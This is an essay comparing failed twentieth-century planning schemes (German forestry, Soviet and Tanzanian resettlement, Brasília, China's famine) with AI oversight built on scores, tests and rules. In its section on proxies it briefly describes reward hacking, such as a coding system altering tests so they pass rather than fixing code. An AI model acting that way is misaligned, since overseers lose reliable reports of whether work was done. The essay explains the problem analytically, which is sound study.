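# Overconfidence in calculability: what failed planning schemes suggest for AI oversight

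## What does it mean to be overconfident in calculability?

Calculability is the assumption that people can state, measure and compute everything relevant to controlling a system. Many twentieth-century governments acted on that assumption when they redesigned farms, forests and cities from a central plan, and some of the results were catastrophic. Developers and regulators may be making the same assumption when they use scores, tests and written rules to oversee and steer AI systems.

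Much of the vocabulary for this subject comes from the political scientist James C. Scott, who lived in Durham, Connecticut. The road between Durham and Guilford is called the Guilford Road in Durham and the Durham Road in Guilford. These names work well for residents but confuse strangers, because Killingworth, Haddam, Madison and Meriden each have a Durham Road too. In a 2010 essay for the online forum Cato Unbound, Scott imagined a driver bleeding after a crash who tells the ambulance dispatcher "the Durham Road", and a dispatcher who has to ask which one. State maps therefore call the road Route 77, and officials can locate any stretch of it by telephone-pole numbers, milestones and town boundaries.

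A road number carries less information than the local name it replaces. Scott pointed out in *Two Cheers for Anarchism* (2012) that a traveller who hears "Route 77" no longer learns where the road goes and has to unfold a map to find out. Other local names describe more than a destination. Cider Hill Road, for example, climbs the hill where the orchard and the cider mill once stood. The economist Donald Boudreaux, replying to Scott in Cato Unbound, agreed that uniform labels lose local knowledge but thought the gain could be large, because they let far more people coordinate. His example was the Social Security number, which lets an American lender judge whether a stranger pays debts on time. Boudreaux also granted that the same labels help a predatory ruler control a population.

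Route 77 adds legibility, the degree to which an outsider can identify, count and compare the things to be governed. States have had to work to achieve it. In 1427 the government of Florence tried to list the name, wealth, residence, landholdings and age of everyone under its rule. A third of households in the city declared a second name, compared with a fifth in the secondary towns and a tenth in the countryside, where neighbours knew each other and didn't need one. Scott says the attempt failed largely because Tuscans saw what the list was for and were slow to cooperate.

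Siding with the foot-draggers every time would be a mistake. An outsider with no independent source of information depends on a local guide, and the guide may lie. Legibility can also serve almost any purpose. Scott observed that a state can use the same identification techniques to deliver vaccinations or to round up its enemies.

### Weber and the belief in calculation

The idea of calculability is older than Scott's work. In a 1917 lecture on making a life in science, published in 1919, the sociologist Max Weber argued that modern people hardly know more about the conditions of their own lives than people in societies without modern science (see Tribe, 2018, *Max Weber's “Science as a Vocation”*). His example was a streetcar passenger, who usually has no idea what makes the streetcar move and simply counts on it.

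In *Science as a Vocation*, Weber argued that people had come to know or believe that they could find out about the conditions they live under whenever they wished. On this view, no mysterious forces prevent them, and "one can, in principle, master all things by calculation". Weber called this the disenchantment of the world.

In *Wissenschaft als Beruf*, Weber puts the line's key verbs in the form German uses for reported speech ("gebe", "könne"). Ethika Politika (2017) concludes from the grammar that he was describing other people's belief, not stating his own, though later writers sometimes quote the line as if he were recommending it. That conclusion seems right, and it fits the rest of the lecture, in which Weber calls it childish to think that a mathematician gets valuable results by sitting at a desk with a ruler and a calculating machine. Someone must first have an idea of which way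 the computation should go. However, the grammar does not show that Weber thought the belief false, and the streetcar passenger in his example is right to count on the streetcar.

Overconfidence in calculability begins when people move from believing that someone could, in principle, work something out to believing that they have already worked it out. A passenger who wants to know how a streetcar works can ask an engineer, because engineers built it. A planner who believes that a farming village is calculable in the same sense has not yet calculated anything, and there may be no engineer to ask, because nobody designed the village.

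In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), Scott called the political form of this overconfidence high modernism, a strong confidence that experts can redesign society and nature from above by scientific planning. He described it as a "muscle-bound" version of the ordinary belief in scientific and technical progress, and insisted that it was not itself science. Its adherents borrowed the authority of science without the habit of doubt. They also tended to judge by eye, so a city or farm that looked regular from above seemed efficient to them, as did the forests that German foresters replanted in straight rows of a single species. Planners, engineers and architects were especially prone to high modernism, as were heads of state on both the left and the right.

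### Local knowledge, tacit knowledge and metis

Critics of planning often run together two kinds of knowledge that a planner may lack.

Local knowledge is what people on the spot know about their particular circumstances, whether or not they can state it. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, called it knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". For example, a shopkeeper who has just counted fourteen tins of white paint on the shelf knows something that nobody at head office knows. The shopkeeper can share this knowledge with head office by writing "14" on a card.

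Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people show in what they do or judge but cannot fully put into words. The term comes from Michael Polanyi, whose view *Knowledge, tacit* (Delaney, 1998) sums up as "we know much more than we can tell". The usual example is riding a bicycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* also uses it to illustrate knowing how to do something, as opposed to knowing that some fact is true, such as that the Red Sox won the 2004 World Series. One can write instructions for riding a bicycle, but Scott remarked that one can scarcely imagine a beginner reading them and riding off at the first try. Riding takes constant small adjustments, which the rider learns only by making them. This knowledge is not local, since someone who learned to ride in Durham can also ride in Guilford.

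The two gaps need different fixes. A head office that lacks the stock count can telephone the shop or install a scanner at the till. But written reports from shopkeepers won't teach anyone at head office to ride a bicycle. Someone there has to practise, or the firm has to hire a person who can already ride and leave the riding to them. So when a critic complains that a plan ignored "knowledge on the ground", it helps to ask whether the planners failed to collect something or whether nobody could have written it down for them.

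Scott's term metis covers both local and tacit knowledge. It means practical skill that comes from long practice in changing local conditions. His best example is the harbour pilot. The captain of a large freighter can navigate the open sea by general rules, but on reaching a major port normally hands the ship to a pilot who knows that harbour, including its tides, shifting sandbars, unmarked reefs and the way the wind comes off the headlands. The pilot could mark some of this on a chart, but not the feel for bringing in an unfamiliar ship in a crosswind. Most metis mixes the local with the tacit in this way, though Scott also counted riding a bicycle, which is tacit but not local. The term therefore describes what a pilot has, but doesn't help much in deciding how much of it a written rule or a database could hold.

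Scott acknowledges that practical knowledge often goes together with domination, monopoly and exclusion. But he argues that formal plans cannot work without some of the practical knowledge that planners tend to dismiss.

### How people steer AI systems

A modern chatbot or coding assistant is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Developers don't set these numbers by hand, but first run an automatic procedure that adjusts them until the program predicts text well. They then train the program further to raise a score called the reward. In outline, the program produces several answers to a request, each answer gets a score, and the procedure adjusts the numbers to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers repeat this many times.

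The score may come from people who compare two answers and pick the better one. Because people are slow and expensive, developers often train a second model to imitate their choices. For computer code, developers can automatically run the program against a set of tests. For essays or medical advice, they may write a rubric, a list of criteria that a person or another model uses to score an answer.

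People first try to control an AI system during training. Before release, developers and outside evaluators test it with fixed questions and staged tasks, and record how often it succeeds, refuses or misbehaves. Legislators and companies also write rules, which may impose duties based on the amount of computation used in training, the score on a test of dangerous abilities, or a customer's intended use. An oversight scheme is any such arrangement that people use to set, check and correct what AI systems do.

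At nearly every step somebody relies on a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing that matters. Governments used proxies long before computers. In the 1790s, under the Directory, France began to tax houses by their number of doors and windows, and it kept the tax until 1917. The number of openings closely tracked the size of a house, and an assessor could count them from outside. In Cato Unbound, Scott called the idea a brilliant stroke. Peasants then built and altered their houses to have as few openings as possible, and, by his account, rural health suffered for more than a century.

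AI training uses the same kind of proxies. Developers want code that works and advice that is good for the user, but they reward code that passes the tests and advice that raters prefer. This gap allows reward hacking, which means getting a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. For example, a coding system might alter the tests so that they pass instead of fixing the program. Goodhart's law is the general observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people use it as a target.

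### Measuring, and being overconfident in measuring

Planners can measure things without being overconfident. Scott wrote that he was "emphatically not making a blanket case" against planning, and he regarded the simplifications of the modern state as vital to welfare and freedom. He thought that a country needs central experts who receive standard information from hundreds of reporting units to control an epidemic. Every such report leaves things out, as a map must to be useful.

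People are overconfident in measurement when they act as if what they have not measured were negligible, and also remove the means of discovering that it matters.

Connecticut did neither with its road. The state printed "Route 77" on the map, and residents kept saying "Guilford Road". If someone put the signs on the wrong road, many people in Durham would soon notice. But if a more zealous highway department struck the old names from every sign and deed and ordered dispatchers to reject any call that used them, some injured drivers would get no ambulance. The department's figures would still look better than before, because they would cover only the calls that dispatchers accepted, and on those calls the ambulances would arrive promptly at the right place. The second part matters so much because, once the outside check is gone, the measurements can improve while the service gets worse.

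Both parts come in degrees, and the first can occur without the second. A company that releases an AI system because it passed a fixed set of tests may well be treating whatever the tests leave out as negligible. If the company also gives outside researchers access, reads complaints from users and can withdraw the system, it has made the kind of ordinary error that people discover and correct. The case is worse if the company dismisses any problem that its tests don't measure.

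### Three claims

The charge that AI oversight repeats the planners' mistake contains three separate claims:

1. Measurement and written rules omit knowledge that matters.
2. This omission helped cause the planning failures of the twentieth century.
3. AI oversight schemes share the fault.

Almost everyone accepts that measurements and rules omit something, so the first claim depends on whether the omissions matter, which varies with the purpose. When a road's name no longer contains its destination, a walker without a map loses useful information, but an ambulance crew loses nothing. Scott's stronger evidence was the work-to-rule strike, in which workers follow every regulation to the letter and production nearly stops. Obeying the rulebook would hardly have that effect if it contained everything production needed.

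The second claim is about causes, and it does not follow from the first, because planners may have ignored something important and still have failed for a different reason. Scott held that a full-scale disaster needs four things together: administrative simplification, high-modernist faith, an authoritarian state willing to use force, and a society too weak to resist. The last two concern power and have little to do with knowledge. His account therefore supports saying that miscalculation "helped cause" the failures, but not much more, and a critic might say that even this overstates its role.

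The third claim needs its own evidence, because a true account of Soviet farms would not settle anything about chatbots. Developers can copy an AI system and run the same test on it ten thousand times, which no ministry could do with a village. They may also leave a great deal unmeasured and still have good ways of learning what they missed. To show that developers share the planners' fault, a critic would have to find actual oversight schemes in which people both treat what they have not measured as negligible and have shut out anyone who could correct them.

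## What happened when states planned by measurement?

Scott's case against high modernism rests largely on four schemes: scientific forestry in Germany, collective farming in the Soviet Union, the resettlement of farmers in Tanzania and the construction of Brasília. The forests left the fullest record because foresters kept measuring them for two centuries. That record supports only part of what Scott said about them.

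### German forests

In the eighteenth century, German princes wanted a steady income from their forests, and their officials feared that wood was running short. Foresters usually divided a forest into one plot for each year the trees took to grow, then cut one plot a year. This method assumed that equal areas held equal amounts of wood. The historian Henry Lowood, in a chapter of Frängsmyr, Heilbron and Rider (1990), *The Quantifying Spirit in the 18th Century*, says the method worked reasonably well for underwood, which people cut every few years. It worked badly for old, tall timber, the real cash crop, because the yield varied too much from plot to plot. It also gave the treasury a figure in acres, when officials there wanted to know how much wood they could sell.

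Around 1760 Johann Gottlieb Beckmann, a forest inspector in Saxony, began to campaign for measuring the wood itself. His assistants walked through the forest side by side, a few yards apart, carrying nails in five colours, one for each size class of tree. Each assistant judged the size of every tree he passed and marked it with the matching nail. At the end of the day the team counted the nails it had left. If a team set out with 1,000 red nails and came back with 380, it had marked 620 trees of the red class. If foresters knew from experience that such a tree gave two cubic metres of wood, they could estimate that the class held about 1,240 cubic metres.

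Mathematicians soon improved on this. Most foresters had valued a tree in proportion to its diameter. Carl Christoph Oettelt, a surveyor, treated the trunk as a cone, whose volume grows with the square of its diameter. A trunk twice as thick as another of the same height therefore holds four times as much wood, but the old rule would have credited it with only twice as much. Oettelt also chopped up stacked firewood to find out how much of a stack was air. He found between 14 and 18 cubic feet of air in a stack of about 110 cubic feet.

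Other foresters compiled yield tables, which listed the amount of wood in a standard tree, or *Normalbaum*. A forester could look up a sixty-year-old pine on good soil by its height and circumference, then measure a sample plot and multiply to estimate the wood in the whole forest without visiting every acre. Johann Hossfeld, who taught mathematics to foresters, argued that one observer might need several years to count every tree, while a mathematician could get a useful formula from a dozen or so careful observations. Georg Hartig, another leading forester, drew up a fold-out plan that ran into the twenty-first century.

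This method estimated timber well. Some trees hold more wood than predicted and others less, but many of these errors cancel out over a whole forest. Averaging over more trees can't correct for what the tables omitted, however. Scott's list of omissions begins with the uses villagers made of the forest: leaves for fodder and thatch, bark for medicine and tanning, fruit, grazing and kindling. The tables also left out the undergrowth, dead wood, fungi and insects that helped keep the soil fertile.

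Foresters then rebuilt the forest to resemble the tables. They cleared the undergrowth and planted large tracts in straight rows, with trees of a single species and age. About three quarters of the species in the old forests had been broadleaf, while the new forests were mostly Norway spruce or Scots pine. A generation of foresters learned from the textbooks of Heinrich Cotta. His model was an irregular patchwork of woodland, which his plan turned into a chessboard over several decades.

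Ease of counting was only one reason for the change. Some of the geometry protected the trees, since foresters could place older stands to shelter younger ones from the wind. *Evaluation of a Restoration Approach After One Century* (2022), a study by German forest scientists, gives other reasons why conifers replaced beech. Conifers were easier to establish on cleared ground and paid better, while young beech suffered from frost and browsing deer. According to the same study, many German forests had already been degraded before the replanting by overcutting, grazing and the removal of leaf litter, partly by villagers.

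#### Success, then decline

The first crop did very well. By Scott's account, the new forests reversed the decline in the wood supply and were so profitable that foresters made little effort to return to mixed woods. Villagers immediately lost their grazing, food and medicines, but the yield figures did not include those losses.

Problems appeared with the second crop. Scott quotes the forester Richard Plochmann, who said that pure spruce commonly dropped one or two site classes over two or three generations. Foresters use site classes to grade how well timber grows in a place. Plochmann put the loss of production at 20 to 30 per cent. Scott attributes the decline to the first spruces having lived off soil that the old forest had built up. Foresters had meanwhile cleared away the litter and dead wood that would have renewed it.

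Forest scientists confirm much of this. *Evaluation of a Restoration Approach After One Century* describes high early yields followed by widespread storm and insect damage, more acid topsoil and, according to research from 1923, weaker spruce growth after repeated crops. It also reports a test of the remedy that some foresters in the Ore Mountains of Saxony tried in the 1920s, when they planted circles of beech, 10 to 25 metres across, inside their spruce stands. Almost a century later, the researchers examined the humus at 41 points along each of four lines through these circles. The most biologically active humus was under the beech, and the benefit reached about 40 metres from the centre of the circle. This supports Scott's point about the soil, although the researchers measured humus and beech seedlings, not timber.

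Later yield figures fit Scott's account less well. In *Forest stand growth dynamics in Central Europe have accelerated since 1870*, Pretzsch, Biber and colleagues (2014) used 36 spruce plots and 22 beech plots, some surveyed since the 1870s. All were single-species and even-aged, the kind of forest Scott blames. Spruce stands of the same age were adding wood about 10 per cent faster in 2000 than in 1960, and growth after 1960 exceeded the range in the old yield tables by 50 to 100 per cent. The researchers attribute the change mainly to warmer and longer growing seasons, with nitrogen from the air probably helping. In a review, Pretzsch, del Río and colleagues likewise credit deposition from the air and climate change, not forest management.

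These findings don't refute the earlier decline, because they mostly concern a later period and an outside boost to growth could hide damage to the soil. The plots also exclude stands hit by storms or bark beetles, two of the main causes of failure in uniform forests. But the findings do make it hard to accept the stronger claim in Scott's essay for Cato Unbound that the long-run consequences for forest health and production were "catastrophic", though he admits in a note that he simplifies. A second crop that yields 70 or 80 per cent of an excellent first one is a serious disappointment, but the forest is still producing timber. In 1938 the forester Franz Heske, whom Lowood quotes, was still telling Americans about Germany's "steadily increasing yields". Heske and Plochmann could both be right, since total output can rise as depleted woods recover even while the second crop in a particular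 stand falls short of the first.

Scott misleadingly says that the word *Waldsterben*, or forest death, entered German to describe the worst results of the simplified forest. *Umweltpolitik und Unsicherheit* (von Detten, 2010) recounts that the debate over *Waldsterben* began in 1981 and 1982 and centred on air pollution. Der Spiegel's *Forest Dieback, Spiegel Article Series* (1981) blamed sulphur from power stations and refineries. It described thinning crowns on 200-year-old firs and dying trees in a carefully tended mixed wood, where Scott's explanation would not lead us to expect them. One soil scientist told the magazine that the first great forests would die within five years.

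The trees did not die, and von Detten says that forest scientists still disagree about why. Cleaner air may have saved the trees, or they may never have been dying. It was hard to tell partly because surveyors judged a tree's health by comparing its crown with that of a tree with all its leaves or needles, and such trees hardly exist. So the people raising the alarm had a standard tree of their own, and they did not know how much real crowns vary from year to year.

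German spruce is declining again. Timber-Online's *The future of the German spruce* (2025) reports from the national forest inventory that spruce stocks fell by 17 per cent between 2012 and 2022, and attributes the decline to the climate. Pine stocks rose over the same period. Foresters had planted both species in uniform stands, so uniformity alone cannot explain the difference, though it may have made the spruce losses worse.

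#### Why the foresters learned so late

A spruce crop could take eighty years to mature, so a forester who planted one in 1800 would not have lived to see it felled or to see how the next one grew. Plochmann thought the harm took about a century to show clearly. The new methods date from roughly 1765 to 1800, but foresters such as Karl Gayer, alarmed by the damage in single-species stands, called for a return to nature only towards the end of the nineteenth century. The beech circles came later still.

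For most of that time the yield figures were both good and accurate. Cotta's school treated the standing trees as capital and the yearly cut as interest, and on those terms the accounts balanced. But the foresters left out the soil, which was also capital. Yields could stay good while the soil was being depleted, just as a family living off savings can spend the same amount every month until the account is nearly empty.

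The delay also let the method spread before its faults were known, and foresters abroad copied it largely because of the results of its first crop. French foresters adopted it in the 1820s, and the British hired a German to manage the forests of India and Burma. According to Scott, German forestry was dominant around the world by the end of the century.

Measurement did eventually reveal the problem. Foresters could detect a fall of one or two site classes only because they had kept records of how well each place grew timber. The old records also allowed Pretzsch and colleagues to show that the yield tables had become far too low.

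### Soviet collective farms

The Soviet leadership wanted farms to run like large factories. Lenin had argued in 1918 that large-scale industry required thousands of people to subordinate their will to one person's. *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots* (DeLong, 1999), a review of Scott's book, quotes the passage as an early statement of the plan for the whole economy. In the countryside, the planners mainly counted the area sown and the grain delivered to the state.

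Those figures left out what a household needed to eat and to plant the next year, what farmers knew about their own fields, and how they would react. From late 1929 the state forced most of the country's roughly 25 million peasant households to merge their land into collective farms. These farms were far easier to supervise, and officials expected them to suit tractors. Many peasants slaughtered their animals rather than hand them over, so farms lost horses and oxen before there were enough tractors to replace them. Officials kept collecting grain after poor harvests.

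In 1932–33 famine struck Ukraine, Kazakhstan and the grain regions of southern Russia. Most estimates put the deaths at about five to nine million. DeLong gives the high estimates for collectivisation as 10 million or so, and reports Scott's view that new archival evidence had, if anything, made them more credible. The figures are not quite comparable, because a total for collectivisation can include people who died during deportation.

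The scheme did not clearly fail by the state's own measure. In a passage DeLong quotes, Scott concedes that the collective farm served "well enough" as a way for the state to decide which crops to grow, set rural pay and take a large share of the grain. A ministry that looked only at deliveries could have called the scheme a success while the people who grew the grain were starving.

Villagers knew about the harm within months, but the government denied the famine in public. The revolutionary Rosa Luxemburg, who died in 1919, had warned against letting a dozen intellectuals decree socialism from behind their desks. She expected public life to wither once people could no longer vote, publish or assemble freely, and she thought only experience could correct the mistakes of a new society.

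### Villages in Tanzania

Tanzania's president, Julius Nyerere, had a reasonable argument for moving farmers into villages. A poor country could provide a school, a clinic, clean water and electricity for a few hundred families living close together, but not for every scattered homestead. To provide these services, officials needed to know how many people lived in villages and whether a lorry could reach the villages.

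Those two facts don't show which soils suit which crops, where cattle can graze through the year, or how far a farmer has to walk to the field. Nyerere also thought it might sometimes be necessary to make every farmer in an area grow a set acreage of a crop, until they saw that it gave them a more secure living.

Between 1973 and 1976, according to DeLong's summary of Scott, the government moved five million farmers and their families into new villages. It placed many of them beside all-weather roads, on land that was unfamiliar or did not suit their crops. Some went to high ground with poor soil. Farmers now lived too far from their fields to guard the crops or control pests properly. Crowding helped spread cholera and livestock diseases, and herders who had to gather their cattle in one place damaged the pasture around it.

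The effect of resettlement on the national harvest is harder to isolate, because drought struck Tanzania in the same years. The evidence about where villages were placed is stronger, because it describes how particular decisions made farming harder, whatever the weather.

Farmers could see much of this as soon as they arrived, and many acted on it. Scott credits them with limiting the harm by running away, smuggling, trading unofficially and dragging their feet. He also credits the weakness of the Tanzanian state, which could not carry out the plan in full.

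### Brasília

In the late 1950s President Juscelino Kubitschek's government built a new capital, Brasília, on the thinly settled plateau of central Brazil. The architect Lúcio Costa's plan fixed the location of almost everything. Following the ideas of the architect Le Corbusier, it put housing, work, recreation, traffic and public administration in separate zones. The planners worked with areas and distances on a drawing, and they had no existing city to survey.

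The plan did away with the ordinary street, where people live, shop, work and run into each other. Scott's better argument against this comes from Jane Jacobs, a writer on cities, who held that a neighbourhood becomes livable when it mixes homes, shops and workplaces, which the plan ruled out. DeLong also quotes Scott's complaint that meeting a friend in the great central square would be like meeting in the Gobi desert. This is weaker evidence, because it is a visitor's impression and many capitals have a ceremonial square that stands empty on a weekday.

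The anthropologist James Holston found in *The Modernist City* (1989) that Brazil's government had made no proper place in Brasília, its new capital, for the workers who built it. The workers rebelled several times and used national symbols to press their claim to a place there. The government eventually settled them in approved satellite cities outside the planned centre. Within about twenty years of the capital's inauguration in 1960, most people in the Federal District lived outside that centre.

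Holston argued that the plan produced the kind of city it was meant to avoid, with familiar Brazilian patterns of settlement appearing from the first day. One reviewer, Alan Gilbert, thought that Holston's chapters on segregation had too little hard data to satisfy most social scientists. But the existence of the satellite cities is not in doubt, and the authorities learned of the omission during construction. The result was also much milder than in the other cases, since the plan caused no starvation and Brasília works as a capital.

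### Where the four cases agree and differ

In each case, people whom the plan had left out felt the loss early. German villagers lost their grazing during the first crop of spruce, decades before any forester noticed a fall in yield. Soviet peasants, Tanzanian farmers and the builders of Brasília felt the harm even sooner. These people knew about the harm, but the figures that planners used to judge success did not include it.

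The foresters wanted timber, and what they left out of their plans eventually reduced their yield. By contrast, the Soviet state got grain, the Tanzanian state got villages and Brazil got its capital, so one can say that those planners had the wrong goal, or did not care enough about the people it harmed. Forestry is therefore the best evidence of the four that an omission can make a plan fail at its own goal, even though the loss was smaller and less permanent than Scott suggests.

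In all four cases the serious damage came from rebuilding things to fit the plan. Counting trees with Beckmann's nails did no noticeable harm to the forests of Saxony. If foresters had counted the old woods and left them standing, a mistake in a table would have meant a bad forecast, which the next count could correct. Foresters could later undo some of the damage by planting beech, and Brazil could build satellite cities, but nothing could reverse the deaths in the Soviet famine. The Soviet and Tanzanian governments also moved people by force, and Scott counted such force among the conditions for a full-scale disaster.

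Scott's book is about schemes that "have failed", as its subtitle says, so his examples can't show how often planning by measurement fails. DeLong asks why Scott began with German foresters rather than with the English agricultural revolution, in which farmers learned through systematic experiment and analysis which patterns of crop rotation and soil treatment would give high, lasting yields. Those farmers measured too, so an estimate of the failure rate would have to include them.

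## Did miscalculation cause the disasters, or did unchecked power?

Scott blamed both miscalculation and unchecked power. He thought a full-scale disaster happened only when four conditions coincided, two to do with calculation and two with power.

The disasters involved calculation, in the form of high-modernist ideology and the administrative ordering of nature and society through maps, censuses and standard units. They also involved unchecked power, because an authoritarian state was willing and able to force a design on people and civil society could not resist it. War, revolution and economic collapse often create these political conditions by bringing in rulers with sweeping powers and breaking up the groups that might have opposed them.

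Elsewhere in the book, Scott gave calculation even less weight. The blog post *high modernism and expert knowledge* (2010) quotes a passage in which he blames "a particularly pernicious combination of three elements". One element merges ordering with high modernism, and the other two concern power.

Counting the conditions for a disaster does not show how much each one matters. A fire needs fuel, air and a spark, so it makes no sense to ask what percentage of the fire came from the spark. But one can still ask whether unchecked power does this sort of harm without any calculation, and how closely the deaths in an actual disaster correspond to the planners' errors.

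Power can do harm without calculation. DeLong gave an example in Cato Unbound from the late Roman Empire, where great landlords hired the emperor's soldiers away from the frontier and used them to intimidate tenants. A tenant named Anoup, whose cattle had died and who had borrowed fifteen gold coins, wrote to his landlord, Flavius Apion, to beg for mercy. He called himself a slave, though legally he was not one. The emperor Justinian objected to the landlords' private troops, but he could not see what went on in the countryside, and his ignorance did not protect Anoup.

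Still, a landlord like Apion could ruin only the people his men could reach. A government that wants to take grain from several hundred million people needs lists, forecasts and quotas, all of which China had in 1959.

### China's famine of 1959–61

Between 16.5 and 45 million people died in China's Great Famine, nearly all of them in the countryside. It came during the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign to rapidly industrialise the country and collectivise its farming. By then the state controlled the growing, storage and distribution of food. It had banned private grain stores and private trade, and it stopped peasants from leaving their villages to look for food.

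Historians broadly agree that the harvest fell in 1959 and that the state then took too much of it. The economists Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) argue in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* that these two facts alone cannot explain the famine, because enough food stayed in the countryside to feed the people there. They subtracted the state's grain collections from the 1959 harvest in 19 provinces and divided the rest among the rural population, which came to 2,329 calories per person per day. They estimated that people, including children and the old, needed an average of 804 calories a day to stay alive and 1,871 for heavy work and healthy growth.

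The 804 figure looks low, but the argument doesn't depend on it, since the average was above the higher figure too. A better objection is that villagers couldn't eat all the grain left to them, because some was used for seed or animal feed and some spoiled. But these losses would have had to take nearly two thirds of the grain to bring the average down to the survival level. It is also unlikely that the state hid collections large enough to leave too little on average. It would have had to take 73 per cent of the harvest, and the recorded share was 24 per cent.

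So some places must have had far less than the average. Meng and colleagues found that death rates during the famine were higher in the provinces that grew more grain per head. In ordinary years, death rates and grain production per head were unrelated. In famines where people buy their food, by contrast, the regions with the worst harvests usually suffer most.

#### How the richer region starves

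Their explanation starts with the quota, the amount of grain the central government planned to take from each place. The government set it at the beginning of each year by estimating the local harvest and subtracting what people there needed for food and seed. It based the estimate on the last harvest it had verified, and because verification often took more than twelve months, the figures were usually at least two years old. Officials collected the grain in October and November, and farms delivered the planned amount even if that left them too little to live on.

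Suppose, for example, that regions A and B have equal populations. The government expects A to grow 300 kilograms per person and B to grow 200, and it wants to leave each region 150 per person. Then the harvest falls by a fifth in both.

| Kilograms per person | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 300 | 200 |
| Quota, fixed in advance | 150 | 50 |
| Actual harvest | 240 | 160 |
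| Left to eat | 90 | 110 |

Suppose people starve if their region keeps less than 95 kilograms, and each region keeps 150 minus the shortfall between its expected and actual harvest. Both shortfalls are a fifth of the harvest, but A's harvest is larger, so A is short by 60 and keeps 90, while B is short by 40 and keeps 110. People in A starve even though the average across the two regions is 100, which is enough.

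No one in this example has to be cruel, or even bad at forecasting over the long run. The government could have avoided the deaths without a better forecast. If it had taken a fixed share of the harvest, half in A and a quarter in B, each region would have kept 120 kilograms per person. The cities would then have borne part of the loss, because the government would have collected 160 kilograms instead of 200 from every two people, one in A and one in B. It could also have kept fixed quotas but set each 20 kilograms per person lower, which would have left A with 110 and B with 130.

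#### Working around false figures

Officials exaggerated harvests during the Great Leap, so a link between high reported output and high mortality might only show where they lied most. Meng and colleagues therefore used data from the years before and after the campaign to estimate how output depended on temperature, rainfall, the suitability of the land for grain, total land area and rural population. These inputs accounted for 93 per cent of the variation in output. They then used the weather, land and population of the famine years to estimate what each province would normally have grown. By these estimates, the more productive provinces still had higher death rates.

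They also ran a check using birth years from the 1990 census instead of harvest reports or death records. A severe famine leaves few survivors born around that time, because small children die and fewer babies are born. They compared the size of these age groups with local growing conditions in 511 counties. Counties with good conditions for grain had fewer survivors born around the famine than expected for their populations, even compared with other counties in the same province.

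The reconstruction predicts harvests from weather and soil, so it doesn't account for the farm workers the campaign moved into industry. If the richer provinces had followed the campaign more eagerly, the reconstruction would overstate their harvests. But by several measures, such as how many people had joined communal dining halls and how many the party had purged in 1957, the richer provinces were if anything less eager.

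#### What the 32 to 43 per cent means

To estimate how many deaths the rigid quotas caused, Meng and colleagues first approximated how much the government had expected each province to grow, using output two years earlier and recent growth. From 1954 to 1964, mortality was roughly level where the harvest met or beat the expectation and tended to rise as the harvest fell further short. They then compared the deaths their model predicted for the actual shortfalls with those it predicted for no shortfall. Depending on whether they adjusted for political zeal and for conditions common to each year, the difference was 32 to 43 per cent of the famine's deaths, which is more than five million people even on the lowest estimate of the death toll.

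The researchers rightly call this calculation crude, but it is much better evidence than an anecdote. They also suspect that the Soviet famine of 1932–33 followed the same pattern. Conservative estimates for Ukraine put the food left after collection at about 1,671 calories a day in the worst year, and the more productive regions again seem to have suffered more.

The study does not show that miscalculation caused about 40 per cent of the deaths and unchecked power the other 60. A comparison between provinces can only detect the effects of things that differed between them. All the provinces were under the same party, with the same bans on storing grain, trading it and moving away, so the study cannot measure what those bans contributed. The bans were also part of how the quotas caused deaths. In the example, people in A starve only because they can't refuse to hand over the 150 kilograms,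 buy some of B's food or walk to B.

Power also helps to explain why the figures were so bad. The party's 1957 purge sent many able officials, including some statisticians, away for re-education. The Standing Committee, a group of about seven, made nearly all decisions on grain, and Mao cut its meetings from twice a week to six times a year. The defence minister, Peng Dehuai, warned of famine at a party meeting in July 1959, months before the autumn collection. The leadership ignored the warning, and some argued that if harvests had fallen, the remedy was stricter enforcement.

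The government even had a sensible reason to ignore local reports. Village leaders knew how much grain they had, but they under-reported it to keep more or over-reported it to win promotion. A quota that did not depend on their reports gave them less reason to lie. Meng and colleagues trace the problem to mistrust, since farmers who must surrender every surplus have no reason to report it honestly. On this account, coercion was largely why the government did not know how much grain there was. Better statistical methods might have shortened the delay, but they could not have made honest reporting safe or worthwhile for village leaders.

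#### Ambitious officials

A rival explanation is mainly political. *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (Kung and Chen, 2011) traced excessive grain collection to the career incentives of provincial leaders. It estimated that political rank alone explained 16.83 per cent of the excess death rate. Meng and colleagues cite the figure as about 16 per cent, attribute it to political radicalism, and treat the finding as complementing their own.

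That number is no longer safe to rely on. In a notice on *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (2023), the American Political Science Review's editors warned that the article may contain errors "that make the core findings unreliable", and that the original data are unavailable. The general idea has better support than the estimate. Kung (2014), in *The Emperor Strikes Back*, compared leaders who ranked just above and just below the line between full and alternate membership of the party's Central Committee. The difference in the grain they collected was three times the average difference between all full and all alternate members. This suggests that the prospect of promotion affected how much grain officials took, but it doesn't show how many people died as a result.

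After the famine, the state kept much the same procurement system, with its fixed quotas and late figures, but its share of the harvest fell from almost 30 per cent in 1960 to about 10 per cent by 1965. Harvests per head later dropped by 5 to 10 per cent several times, and no famine followed. Lower quotas were not the only change, since the government had also abandoned the most extreme policies of the Great Leap, and no later harvest fell as far as the one in 1959. But the party still ruled unchecked and still forecast badly, and the lower quotas left a margin for its errors.

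The Chinese case is best read as a common planning error that the planners' power turned into mass death. They took nearly all the grain above what they thought people needed, as if the forecast were exact. People who were free to keep their own grain would have fed themselves before meeting any quota.

### Plans that worked

If overconfident calculation is dangerous mainly when used by people nobody can refuse, many centrally designed schemes should have turned out well. Scott's critics easily find examples.

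The economist Paul Seabright began his review of *Seeing Like a State* in the London Review of Books with the story of a vineyard. In the early 1970s Aimé and Véronique Guibert, a wealthy couple who had never made wine, bought land in the Languedoc in southern France. Two professors, one of winemaking and one of vineyard geology, told them that the site was ideal in theory and that they could rival the great wines of Bordeaux by following the science closely. The couple followed this advice, and a leading French guide compared their first declared vintage, from 1978, to Château Lafite. Their wine later sold for £65 a bottle.

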